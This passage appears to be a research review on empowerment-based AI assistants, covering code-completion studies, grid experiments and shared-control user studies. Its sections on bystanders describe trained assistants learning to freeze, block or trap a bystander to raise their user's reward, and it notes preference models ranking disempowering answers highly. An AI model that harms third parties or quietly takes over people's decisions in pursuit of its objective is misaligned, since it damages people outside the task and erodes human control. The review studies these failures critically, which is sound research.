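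In the paper's model of coding, text only accumulates, so the later text always includes the token. The subtracted term is therefore zero, and the bound becomes an equality. Empowerment then equals unpredictability, so an arbitrary variable name can score as highly as the choice of algorithm. An important decision can also score almost nothing. If most similar programs use `<` in one place and this programmer needs `<=`, the assistant will probably fill in `<`.

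The language model that estimates probability is given only the code, not the problem the program has to solve, so choices that depend on the task tend to look uncertain. This helps to pick out real decisions. However, the programs were written by a language model, Gemma-3-27B. Ellis and colleagues used one attempted solution to each of 4,138 programming-contest questions and did not remove solutions that failed.

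### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with language models playing the programmer. In each of up to 50 turns, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens. The table gives the share of 554 contest problems for which the finished program passed the tests. The comparison assistants included untrained ones, some with a cap on length, and ones trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

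| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best rival | Llama-70B as programmer: Empower | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every case, though its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is about one standard error. The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations, but the abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits this figure. The closest increases in the tables are 191% (28.2% against 9.7%, with Llama-70B as the programmer) and 184% (17.6% against 6.2%, with Gemma), both for the same assistant, Llama-3.1-8B. With Gemma as the programmer, the average increase across the three assistants is 117% over an assistant trained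 on ordinary continuations to write 20 tokens.

The tables don show how the simulated programmers performed without an assistant. This is a serious gap, because each programmer was a larger model than any of the assistants. Gemma might have solved more than 18% of the problems alone, in which case Empower lowered its score, though by less than the other assistants did.

Ellis and colleagues also devised a "discounted pass rate", which counts each correct program for less if the programmer had to read or write more text:

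0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program that took 300 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.88. Empower led on this measure too, but the discount is so mild that the scores mostly reflect the pass rates.

### Eighteen people, one problem each

For the user study, Ellis and colleagues recruited 18 people and gave each of them one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked on the problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither participants nor researchers could see which assistant was which.

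Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower at η = 4. The other, Base-20, had no Empower training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them to the other versions.

| | Empower | Base-20 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more in practice | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
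| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 | |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | |

The 78% is 14 out of 18 people. The p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, meaning it counts only results in Empower's favour, and a two-sided test gives 0.03. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. For relevance, 11 of the 18 chose Empower, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants agreed most about deletions, with 17 of the 18 saying they had to delete Empower's work less often.

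The p-value for acceptance warrants more caution. Treating all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent gives about the same value, but suggestions to the same person for the same program are related, and there were only 18 people.

At these rates, a person accepted about 17 of Empower's suggestions and 21 of Base-20's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, that came to about 730 characters from Empower and 1,700 from Base-20, and people later deleted 22% of the Empower text and 16% of the Base-20 text. These figures are rough because accepted suggestions may well have been shorter than average, but people seem to have deleted fewer of Empower's characters mainly because they had accepted fewer.

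Empower's main advantage may be that it gave people less to read. It showed each person about 9,000 characters of suggestions, compared with 27,000 from Base-20. Less unwanted text helps someone who has already spent 25 minutes on a problem and knows roughly what to type. Someone starting on an unfamiliar problem might prefer longer suggestions as a source of ideas.

Ellis and colleagues do not report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, or how long they took. This information probably exists, because participants could run test cases and handed in their files. A difference would have been hard to detect among 18 people who had already tried the problem. Still, without these results, the study shows that people liked the assistant but not that they achieved more with it.

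### Stopping early for other reasons

Base-20's suggestions were nearly twice as long as Empower's, so the user study can't separate the effect of where Empower stops from the effect of shorter suggestions. Base-10, the untrained model with a limit of ten tokens, would have been a better comparison. When Llama-70B simulated the programmer, it accepted Base-10's suggestions more often than Empower's with all three assistant models. But fewer of its programs passed with Base-10, and assistants trained to write exactly ten tokens did worse still. This is reasonable evidence that Empower's choice of stopping points helps somewhat beyond keeping suggestions short, at least for simulated programmers.

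That evidence comes from a different threshold, though. The simulations used η = 0.32, so every training example had a probability above 80%. The study used η = 4, which lowered the minimum to 6%. If each token had a 95% chance, an example could be up to four tokens long at η = 0.32 and 54 at η = 4. At η = 4, an example could even include three decisions that each had a 50% chance, which is hard to describe as completing only the obvious. People in the pilot preferred the version that stopped later, so the best threshold for simulated programmers was apparently not the best one for people.

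Commercial tools have achieved similar gains in acceptance without using empowerment. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the suggestions they see in JetBrains' editors, several times the rate for either assistant in the 18-person study. De Moor and colleagues trained a filter that uses signals such as typing speed to hide suggestions people would probably reject. In tests with between 157 and 278 users per programming language, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, compared with Empower's 31%. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, although these falls were not statistically significant. A higher acceptance rate can therefore come with less help overall, as may have happened with Empower.

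Tencent researchers reached a rule much like Empower's by considering effort. In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to leave a blank where they were uncertain and continue with the code after it, because filling a blank takes less work than finding and fixing a wrong guess. If a wrong guess takes four times as much work as a blank, the model should leave a blank whenever its best guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. In their offline tests, this reduced expected editing effort by 19% to 50%. The programmer still makes the uncertain decisions, but the researchers justify this by the work it saves, which could also explain the preference for Empower.

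More generally, a user's preference for an assistant is weak evidence that it leaves them in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined preference models, which learn to predict which responses people will favour and are used to help train chatbots. On 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, such a model sometimes ranked those answers above the alternatives. The paper suggests that people may favour disempowering answers in the short term, and recommends adding empowerment to the training signal. Code completion is a much narrower case, but a programmer could also like an assistant that was gradually taking over their decisions.

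*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes empowerment as a way to evaluate agents without hand-made benchmarks, rather than to train them to assist. It measures the agent's own control, so a high score would not show that the agent's users had gained any. The ICML version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* still relies on the 18-person study. Its lay summary suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy work and leaves them the interesting part. That is plausible, but the questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, not whether participants felt that the decisions were theirs.

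## When helping the user takes control from a bystander

The experiments so far judged an assistant almost entirely by its effect on the user, but users often have other people around them. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) give the example of care, where a device meant to make one person more independent may also affect relatives and carers. Their short conference abstract reports that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's.

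In November 2025, the same researchers posted a full study, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which introduced a set of test grids called Disempower-Grid. They designed the first grids by hand, then added randomly generated grids and a theorem in a revised version retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. On the random grids, assistants trained on the user's empowerment left a bystander with less control in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. For assistants based on goal inference, the range was 49% to 96%.

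### Two people and an assistant

A user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal, and neither one's points depend on the other's. Their only reason to compete is the limited space. Training rewards the assistant only for helping the user.

The assistant has one of four sets of abilities:

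- **Push only.** It walks around the grid and pushes boxes next to it.
- **Push and pull.** It can also pull a box back, so it can undo a bad push.
- **Move any box.** It has no body and can move any box on the grid into a free neighbouring cell.
- **Move and freeze.** It can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The random assistant sometimes does harm by accident, which matters most in the freezing condition. If an assistant picks at random among 18 actions, one of which freezes the bystander, the bystander will spend about a fifth of its time frozen. A trained assistant that never froze the bystander would then leave the bystander better off than a random one, even if it was slightly obstructive in other ways.

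The user and the bystander are programs that plan the shortest route to their goals. They can take a different route when a box moves, but they don't learn, change how they behave towards the assistant, or ask it to stop. Each game lasts 50 steps, and each assistant trains for 1.25 million steps.

Both the assistant's reward and the measure of the bystander's loss cover only the next three steps. In an empty five-by-five grid, 10 of the 25 cells are within three steps of a corner, and 21 are within three steps of the centre. If the assistant seals a doorway four steps from the bystander, the measured loss doesn't change until the bystander gets closer.

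The score is also much lower than empowerment as usually defined, because it counts only the effect of a person's first action and assumes everyone moves at random after that. Someone in a long corridor who can go left, go right or stay put has 2.81 bits of empowerment over three steps, because they could choose to end up in any of seven cells. The same person scores 0.33 bits by Yang and colleagues' method, because the two random steps make the final position depend less on the first action. If a box confines the person to two cells, empowerment falls to 1 bit and the score to 0.01. The score does fall when someone loses options, but it doesn't measure how many they have left.

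### How often the bystander lost control

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and trained assistants on each layout. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| Assistant's abilities | Trained on the user's empowerment | Goal inference | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | 43% | 49% | No |
| Push and pull | 56% | 61% | No |
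| Move any box | 31% | 58% | Yes |
| Move and freeze | 27% | 96% | Yes |

With 100 layouts each, gaps of 5 or 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but gaps of 27 and 69 points are too large for that. Empowerment therefore did no worse than goal inference when the assistant had a body, and much better when it didn't.

In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues tested four rewards based on the user's empowerment or choice, and all four harmed the bystander in every hand-designed example. They concluded that assistants without goals are not inherently safer than assistants with them. The results from the random layouts change that conclusion. They support the broader point that an assistant working for one person can harm another however its designers define help, and they give some reason to think that empowerment is the safer of the two approaches for bystanders.

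The name "goal inference" may be misleading here because, according to the study's appendix, an assistant whose reward is the user's chance of reaching a goal can see that goal. If this applies to the assistants in the table, they knew exactly what the user wanted when they harmed bystanders, and better inference would not have prevented the harm.

The rates also depend on how the program built the layouts. It looked for a starting cell with few open neighbours, put the user there and placed boxes around the cell. It then gave the bystander a reachable goal and tried to keep the remaining boxes off the shortest route to it. This layout gave the user a lot to gain and the bystander something to lose. The rates could be quite different if both started free or both started trapped. Yang and colleagues say that a trapped user makes the contrast stronger but isn't necessary for the effect.

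The rates also do not measure how much control bystanders lost, because a layout counts once whether the bystander loses a little control or can no longer move.

### Blocked, shut in and frozen

Yang and colleagues describe four ways in which bystanders lost control. In one, the assistant stands on the bystander's goal, so the bystander can't reach it, but the bystander's empowerment hardly changes. On open floor, losing one neighbouring cell lowers one-step empowerment only from 2.32 bits to 2. The goal counts as just another cell in the empowerment measure, so this harm is probably worse than the scores suggest.

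The assistant can also create a bottleneck. In one of the hand-designed grids, the bystander has to leave through a hallway that only one party can use at a time. The assistant blocks the hallway by pushing a box to the right and never pulls it back. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had moved out of the way.

A simplified version shows why the reward does not discourage the push. Suppose the user is stuck and the bystander can stay where it is, go further into the hallway or leave. Counting the cells that each can reach in one step gives these scores:

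| Assistant's choice | User | Bystander | User's score alone | Both scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.58 |
| Push the box into the hallway | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 2 |
| Step aside | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 | 2.58 |

Pushing the box and stepping aside give the user the same score, so an assistant that considers only that score has no reason to prefer the harmless option.

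A tie doesn't explain why the trained assistants pushed the box so consistently. They may have done so because the score assumes that the bystander wanders at random. A wandering bystander sometimes gets in the user's way, which makes the user's actions less reliable, so shutting the bystander in the hallway could raise the user's score slightly.

The assistant can also disempower a bystander without making a harmful move. When a box traps a bystander, the assistant leaves the box in place because freeing the bystander earns no reward. A random assistant would probably move the box eventually, so neglect counts as disempowerment relative to that baseline, although many people would judge it less harshly than blocking someone's way.

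The most direct way for an assistant to take control from a bystander is to freeze it. A frozen bystander's next action doesn't affect where it will be, so its empowerment score is zero until the freeze ends. Thirteen freezes in a row would cover a whole 50-step game. In a hand-designed grid, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. The user's empowerment rose at the same time. The reward didn't depend on the bystander's empowerment, so the assistant must have found that the user did better when the bystander couldn't move.

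In the random layouts, empowerment seemed to give the assistant only a weak reason to freeze people. When an assistant that could already move any box was also able to freeze people, the rate for empowerment stayed about the same (31% without the freeze, 27% with it), while the rate for goal inference rose from 58% to 96%.

The explanation for this gap is still a hypothesis. A goal-inference assistant helps the user reach one particular cell, so it benefits from keeping the route clear. A moving bystander might cross that route, so freezing the bystander for the whole journey helps. By contrast, the user's empowerment depends on what is within a few steps of the user. A bystander on the far side of the grid barely affects it, and one frozen right beside the user becomes an obstacle. If this is correct, assistants trained on empowerment should mainly freeze bystanders who are close to the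 user but not directly in the way, and goal-inference assistants should also freeze those farther away. Recording where each freeze happened would be a simple test.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The results offer little evidence that giving the assistant fewer abilities protects bystanders. In the hand-designed grid, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but it harmed the bystander about as much. The push-only assistant also couldn't undo a push that had left a box against a wall.

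On the random layouts, the push-only assistant disempowered the bystander less often than the one that could also pull (43% versus 56%), but that difference could be due to chance. The rate was lower still, at 31%, for the bodiless assistant, which could reach every box on the grid. It has no body to block a hallway or occupy someone's goal, and it can free the user without traveling to them. Greater reach therefore seems to have been safer than a physical presence in a crowded space, at least for assistants trained on empowerment. With goal inference, the bodiless assistant and the one that could push and pull had about the same rate.

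### When small losses add up

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander ends up with less empowerment than it would have had with a random assistant. A trade-off action increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's. A random assistant takes some of these by accident, and the excess trade-off mass is how many more the trained assistant takes. The condition is that the harm from these extra actions is greater than anything the bystander could gain from the rest of the assistant's behaviour.

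Suppose the excess trade-off mass is 2, or roughly two extra trade-offs per game, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 units. Together they reduce it by at least 0.6. If the assistant's other actions increase the bystander's empowerment by at most 0.4 compared with a random assistant, the net loss is at least 0.2.

An assistant could disempower a bystander through many small losses, none of which looks serious by itself. Ten extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.06 have the same effect as two that each reduce it by 0.3. The theorem also applies when the user and the bystander want compatible things, as long as the assistant chooses these trade-offs more often than it would by chance.

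The theorem explains how the harm accumulates but doesn't predict where it will happen, so it has limited use as a safety check. If the assistant's other actions could raise the bystander's empowerment by up to 0.7, a loss would no longer be guaranteed, and the bystander might lose or gain. A designer also can't calculate the excess trade-off mass from a map of the grid, because it depends on how the assistant behaves. In most cases the designer would have to train the assistant and watch it, and by then could measure the bystander's empowerment directly.

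### Rewarding the assistant for both people

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the reward. Yang and colleagues added the two people's empowerment scores with equal weight, an objective they call joint empowerment. This largely protected the bystander, although they had expected it to fail, but it left the user worse off.

They credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), which used the same name for a different quantity. Joint empowerment in that paper is the information that everyone's combined actions carry about the next state. Suppose two people each press one of two buttons, and a light comes on only if they press different ones. Together they can decide whether the light comes on, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. But if each assumes that the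 other presses at random, neither has any control over the light, and their individual empowerments add up to 0.

Van der Heiden and colleagues also used empowerment for a different purpose. They added it to the task reward that all their agents shared, and found that it helped the agents coordinate. Because those agents succeeded or failed together, the experiments could not test what happens when one party gains at another's expense.

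All 110 layouts in Yang and colleagues' trial were variations on a single hand-designed grid, the push-and-pull grid with the hallway. A program moved the goals and a key that people had to collect first, but left the walls, boxes and starting positions as they were. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts (96%), compared with 56% of random layouts when it had the same abilities. The higher figure therefore measures how reliably this hallway causes the problem, not how common the problem is. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there.

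Yang and colleagues compared the two objectives on the 106 layouts where the harm had occurred. Using only these layouts favours the remedy, because some of the measured losses may have been due to chance and would have shrunk anyway. The effect must be small, since only four layouts were left out.

According to the main results, joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The appendix to the first version has these groups the other way round, with the bystander gaining empowerment in 51 layouts and still losing some in 55. The bystander's empowerment was on average 2.08% higher than with a random assistant in the layouts where it gained, and 0.59% lower in the others, though that drop could be chance. Joint empowerment mostly stopped the assistant from doing harm and gave the bystander little extra control.

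Across the 106 layouts, protecting the bystander significantly reduced the user's reward compared with an assistant that served only the user, and significantly increased the bystander's. In the original hallway grid, however, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having help.

The conference abstract had described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant "empower one person without harming another." The trial supports this only in the sense that the user still gets some help, since protecting the bystander reduces the user's reward. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues questioned whether an assistant that gives up so much of its user's reward is a good assistant. In the revised version, they add that such an assistant may be better aligned with society's values, and leave the choice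 open.

### How much a bystander should count

The trial compared only two weights for the bystander, zero and one, but a designer could choose one in between. In the hallway example, where stepping aside helped the user as much as pushing the box, any weight above zero would make the assistant step aside. The size of the weight matters more when the assistant can't help the user without harming the bystander. Suppose the only way to raise the user from 1 bit to 2 is to take the bystander from 1.58 bits to 0. With equal weights, the total falls by 0.58, so the assistant leaves the boxes alone. If the bystander counts half as much as the user, the total rises by 0.21, so the assistant traps the bystander. A small weight might therefore prevent careless harm while barely reducing the user's empowerment, but it would not protect the bystander when the two people's interests conflict.

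Adding the scores also ignores how control is divided between the user and the bystander. Even with equal weights, the assistant would trap the bystander if doing so gained the user more than 1.58 bits. Under the rule that Heitzig and Potham propose for several people, which gives the most weight to those with the least power, the assistant would not trap the bystander however much the user gained.

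That rule raises a different problem for an assistant, because it gives the user no priority over anyone else. Under its axioms, the total depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one counts as an improvement. If the user has 3 bits and the bystander 1, the planner would favour moving a bit from the user to the bystander. In Yang and colleagues' grids, the trapped user is usually the weaker party, so the rule would favour the user at first. Once the user was free, it might favour the bystander instead. This could suit a robot in a public building, but someone who had bought a mobility aid might object.

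Both methods need a model of everyone they are meant to protect. Yang and colleagues point out that the joint score requires knowing what actions each bystander could take, which may be unrealistic with several strangers around. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes adding a different term to the reward, based on how well others in the environment can expect to do in the future. In its most general form, this term makes no assumptions about how many others there are or what actions they can take, but it requires some estimate of what would count as a good outcome for them, the kind of information empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

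## How closely the tests resembled real use

Most of the evidence so far comes from programs that play the user in small, artificial worlds. The main studies with people had 50 participants in total, all using a computer, and none of the experiments involved a physical robot. The conditions of each test were:

| Test | User | Task | What the assistant had | Horizon | Compared with | Tuned using task success |
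|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | Greedy program | Small grid with blocks, up to 1,000 steps | Simulator, positions of user and blocks | Fixed number of steps | Goal inference, oracle | Nothing reported |
| Du and colleagues, lander | 4 programs, then 20 people | Landing game, up to 1,000 steps | Simulator, last 20 commands, reward for landing at the right site | Fixed number of steps | Same copilot without the bonus | Weight of the bonus |
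| *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* | Programs | Two small grids, foraging, tag | User's movements or policy | Varied in the grids, one step in foraging | AvE, assistants trained to cooperate | Horizon and discount factor compared |
| Reddy and colleagues, mouse | 12 people | Moving a cursor to a target, under 30 minutes | User's commands and their effects | One step | Random settings | Nothing reported |
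| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Programs, one imitating recorded players | Five-by-five grid with 2 to 10 blocks, three Overcooked kitchens | Full state, user's actions | Random, about 10 steps on average in the grid | AvE, reward inference, random; goal inference in the grid | Nothing reported |
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | Language models, then 18 people | One Python problem, up to 15 minutes per assistant | Existing programs, user's code so far | No fixed length | Untrained model limited to 20 tokens | Nothing reported; pilot participants' preferences decided the versions |
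| Heitzig and Potham (2025) | Program | One small grid with a key and a door | List of possible goals, model of how users behave | Discount factor of 0.99 | Nothing | Nothing reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Route-planning programs as user and bystander | Five-by-five grids, 50 steps | Simulator, positions but not goals | 3 steps | Random assistant, goal inference | Nothing reported |

"Nothing reported" does not rule out tuning. Training a neural network involves many settings, and researchers usually try several before they publish.

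### What the tests have in common

In every test where the assistant acted beside the user in a shared space, a program played the user. People took part only when the assistant mediated their control of a machine or suggested text for them to accept. The experiments therefore give no evidence about how a person reacts when an assistant rearranges the space around them, the situation most of the grids represent.

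Most of the goals are places, such as a cell, a landing site or a target on a screen. Du and colleagues chose such goals so that they could compare their method with goal inference, and they left users with more general preferences to later work. Being able to reach more places usually helps someone who wants to get somewhere, but it may not help someone who wants a quiet room or wants their desk left as it is. Overcooked and the code study are closer to real use in this respect, because making a soup or a working program takes a series of different steps.

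Extra options also do the user very little harm. A program in a grid doesn't get confused by having many choices, and it never has to close the doors that an assistant has opened. If an assistant unlocked every door in a house, the owner could go to more places for the next minute, but burglars could get in that night. A game that ends after 50 steps and then resets would record only the benefit. The main exceptions are the dead-end task, where the user has to give up options to reach its goal, and the bystander tests, where the harm falls on someone else.

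The sessions with people were short too. If their lander games had the same 1,000-step limit as the training games, each person flew with each copilot for at most 17 minutes. The programmers had up to 15 minutes with each assistant. None of the studies reports bringing people back on another day, so the results can't show whether people come to rely on an assistant, tire of it or forget how to do without it.

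Tests in which the goals are places, or in which extra options have no downside, make empowerment-based assistants look better than they should, because having more options is then almost the same as being better off. Short sessions could make the assistants look better or worse, because they miss harms that develop slowly but also give people little time to learn how to use the help.

### What small tests can establish

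A grid is a good place to start because researchers can vary the assistant's abilities, its objective and the layout separately. Yang and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose and did not try to imitate any particular place where people might use an assistant. When they changed only the objective and kept the layouts the same, the share of bystanders who lost control changed greatly, so the difference must have come from what the assistants had learned to do.

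Training one assistant in one of these grids takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. Yang and colleagues needed at least 800 assistants, two for each of 400 layouts (one per objective), which takes about 40 hours. If people played the user at one step per second, the same training would take more than 30 years.

When training takes little compute, researchers can also repeat a run. In one layout, the assistant moved boxes to create a narrow gap and then stood in it, but the results varied widely between runs, which suggests that it did not learn to do this every time. From a single run, researchers could have wrongly concluded that it always learned this behaviour or never did.

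Failures are also easier to explain in a grid. If the assistant leaves a block on top of the user's goal, it's clear what went wrong. If a real robot arm fails to move a box, the cause could be its objective, its camera or its grip.

We learn much less from a small test about how often a problem will occur. No one knows, for example, how often a real home or office resembles the layouts in the bystander experiments. Settings such as the horizon may not transfer either, as the corridor example showed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their grids may not represent places where movement is continuous, the assistant sees only part of the scene, and people interact for a long time.

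A failure in a grid is therefore more informative than a success. It shows that an objective can produce harmful behaviour even when the assistant has accurate information and a simple job, whereas a success may depend on those conditions.

### Programs in place of people

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most recent evidence on whether results with simulated users predict results with real ones. It describes a simulated environment in which an assistant sees what the user sees, as if through smart glasses, and gives spoken advice on what to do. An AI model normally plays the user, turning the advice into actions such as grabbing a cup or opening a fridge. The 120 tasks include putting away chemicals safely and finding a lost tool. The software measures success by the final state of the objects.

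To check the simulated user, Wang and colleagues had three people take over its role in the simulator for 36 of the tasks. Each person worked with four assistants.

| Assistant | Tasks completed with the simulated user | Average with three people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 21.3% |

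The scores with the simulated user and with people are much closer here than in the Overcooked study, where teams with people earned a fraction of what teams with a model of human play did. As before, the same assistant ranked first with both the simulated user and people, but the two in the middle swapped places.

When Claude Fable 5.1 was the assistant, the simulated user and a person both succeeded or both failed on 84.3% of individual tasks on average, compared with 85.2% for two people. Unrelated results would have matched only about half the time at these success rates.

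This is encouraging, but the task is very different from the ones in the empowerment experiments. Wang and colleagues instructed their simulated user to follow the assistant's guidance rather than its own intentions. It completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without help. When the user contributes so little, it is not surprising that replacing it with a person changes little. In the grids and in Overcooked, the user pursues its own goal and the assistant has to adapt to that goal. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to users who follow instructions and call the support for it preliminary.

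An obedient user would have no effective empowerment by ESR's measure. If the assistant says "open the fridge" and the user always obeys, the user's action adds no information beyond the assistant's. Wang and colleagues therefore validated simulated users for a kind of help that an empowerment-based assistant would have little reason to give.

Before testing with people, the researchers tried four AI models as the user, and the choice of model changed each assistant's score by at most three tasks out of 36. Swapping the simulated partner in Overcooked in the same way would show whether the ESR assistant had learned to help cooks in general or only the imitation player it trained with.

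Even a crude simulated user has an advantage over a recording, because it responds to what the assistant does. Wang and colleagues also turned their tasks into questions about a fixed series of images. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 65% of the planning questions correctly but completed only 25% of the planning tasks when it had to guide a user through them. The empowerment experiments all met this basic standard of realism, because the user's next move depended on the situation the assistant's actions had created.

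On balance, simulated users probably make the assistants look more helpful than they would be with real people, especially when researchers train and test an assistant with the same program, because the assistant can learn to rely on how that program behaves. Simulated users can also make the assistants look less helpful. In the lander study, people gained more from the bonus than did the simulated pilot that the copilots first trained with.

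### People who change their behaviour

Most of the simulated users followed the same rule however the assistant behaved. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested whether people do the same. Many goal-inferring assistants assume they do, and interpret a person's commands as if the person were controlling the machine without help.

In one experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles. They played for a minute at each of three levels of help. With direct control, only their key presses steered the ball. With assistance, half the ball's movement came from their key presses and half from a program that guessed which bubble they wanted. With "guided autonomy", the program did all the steering and used their key presses only to guess the target.

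People popped more bubbles with each increase in help, but they also played differently. With direct control, they aimed at particular bubbles or looked for patterns. With assistance, many steered towards a cluster and left the details to the program. With guided autonomy, 18 of the 24 described following the program's lead and 10 described pressing keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses confirmed that people changed direction less as help increased.

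This matters for any assistant that learns from what the user does. A user who presses keys at random because the program seems to be in charge gives misleading clues about their goal. An ESR-style assistant would also have trouble, because it would have learned what followed from the user's old habits. AvE's estimates depend on what the user could do, so a change of habits would not affect them directly, but AvE would not detect that the user had stopped trying.

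In the other experiment, 30 people in a public walkway used a joystick to position a robot arm above one of two cups of sweets. A program supplied half of the arm's sideways movement and worked against them by pulling the arm towards three false goals, none of which was at a cup. People still grasped a cup in 35% of their first four attempts.

Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty for each person's next four attempts:

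| Successes in the first four attempts | People | Next setting | Success rate at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | Slower arm, person supplies 80% of the movement | 95% |
| 2 | 9 | Unchanged | 44% |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | Faster arm, person supplies 20% of the movement | 50% |

Everyone succeeded at least once. Some people found positions that nobody had designed into the system, where the pulls roughly balanced, so the arm stayed above the cup without much correction.

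The evidence that people improved with practice is weaker. Within each set of four attempts, Aronson and Short compared the last two with the first two. Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, 13 had the same number and four had one fewer. The average gain was 0.3 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56. Some of that gain could come from getting used to the joystick, and many participants had watched others before their turn. Someone could also overcome some of the pull without understanding it, by correcting the arm whenever it drifted. That would be a weaker explanation for the results at the hardest setting, where the program's share of the movement was four times the person's.

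Aronson and Short caution that both tasks were simple and the sessions short. People may not adapt as well to a complicated assistant whose behaviour is hard to predict. An assistant that keeps learning, as the lander copilots did, is also harder to adapt to because its behaviour keeps changing.

Testing with fixed users probably understates how well people would do with these assistants, because people can adapt. A cook whose partner kept standing in front of the pot, for example, might learn to get there first. But a good score with people is also weaker evidence that the assistant is good, since they may be making up for its faults. Adapting also doesn't help when the assistant removes every option, as when a bystander can't move for several steps.

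The main exception is the passive behaviour that appeared under guided autonomy. If people respond to help by trying less, tests with users who never give up would make the assistant look better than it is. A one-minute game is long enough to reveal this response, but too short to show how strong it would become over months.

### A robot arm on a table

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a current study of shared control on a physical robot. Its system uses an existing AI model that turns camera images and a spoken instruction into movements of a robot arm. The model makes the large movements on its own. When the arm seems about to grasp or release something, which is where such models often fail, the system prompts the person to take over with a joystick. The person can also intervene at any other time.

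Seventeen people with no experience of the system each used a robot to rearrange a tabletop to match a photograph. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in separate cups. They had seven minutes and decided for themselves what to tell the robot. After a practice session, they did the task with the full system, the joystick alone and spoken commands alone.

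| | Full system | Joystick alone | Spoken commands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the five sub-tasks completed | 91.3% | 96.3% | 13.7% |
| Average time | 324.5 seconds | 305.9 seconds | Ran out of time |

People had to do less with the full system than with the joystick alone. They gave commands for 56.5% of the time, or about three minutes, and rated the task as less demanding mentally and physically. The system did not make them faster or more successful.

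Song and colleagues could identify this benefit only because they measured effort and included an unassisted condition. If they had compared their system only with the AI model working from spoken commands, it would have seemed to improve success hugely. Neither the lander study nor the Overcooked tests included an unassisted condition. This omission is more likely to make the assistants look better than they were than worse, because users might have done as well or better without help.

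Participants rated the full system as quicker than the joystick, although it was 19 seconds slower on average, so a questionnaire can't replace measurements of what people achieved. They also trusted the system less, and Song and colleagues conclude that some of the gain in ease came with a loss of direct control. An assistant meant to empower people should do well on trust and direct control, but success rates and landing rates don't measure either.

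Physical tasks can fail in ways that the grids leave out. At one point, the robot's camera lost sight of a cup and the arm tried to drop the pen in the wrong place. At another, the arm stayed at the drawer after the person had told it to fetch the grape. Both times, the person had to correct the arm. Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their simulated environment, where mistakes in seeing or remembering the scene accounted for 70% to 86% of the first errors in failed tasks, depending on the assistant.

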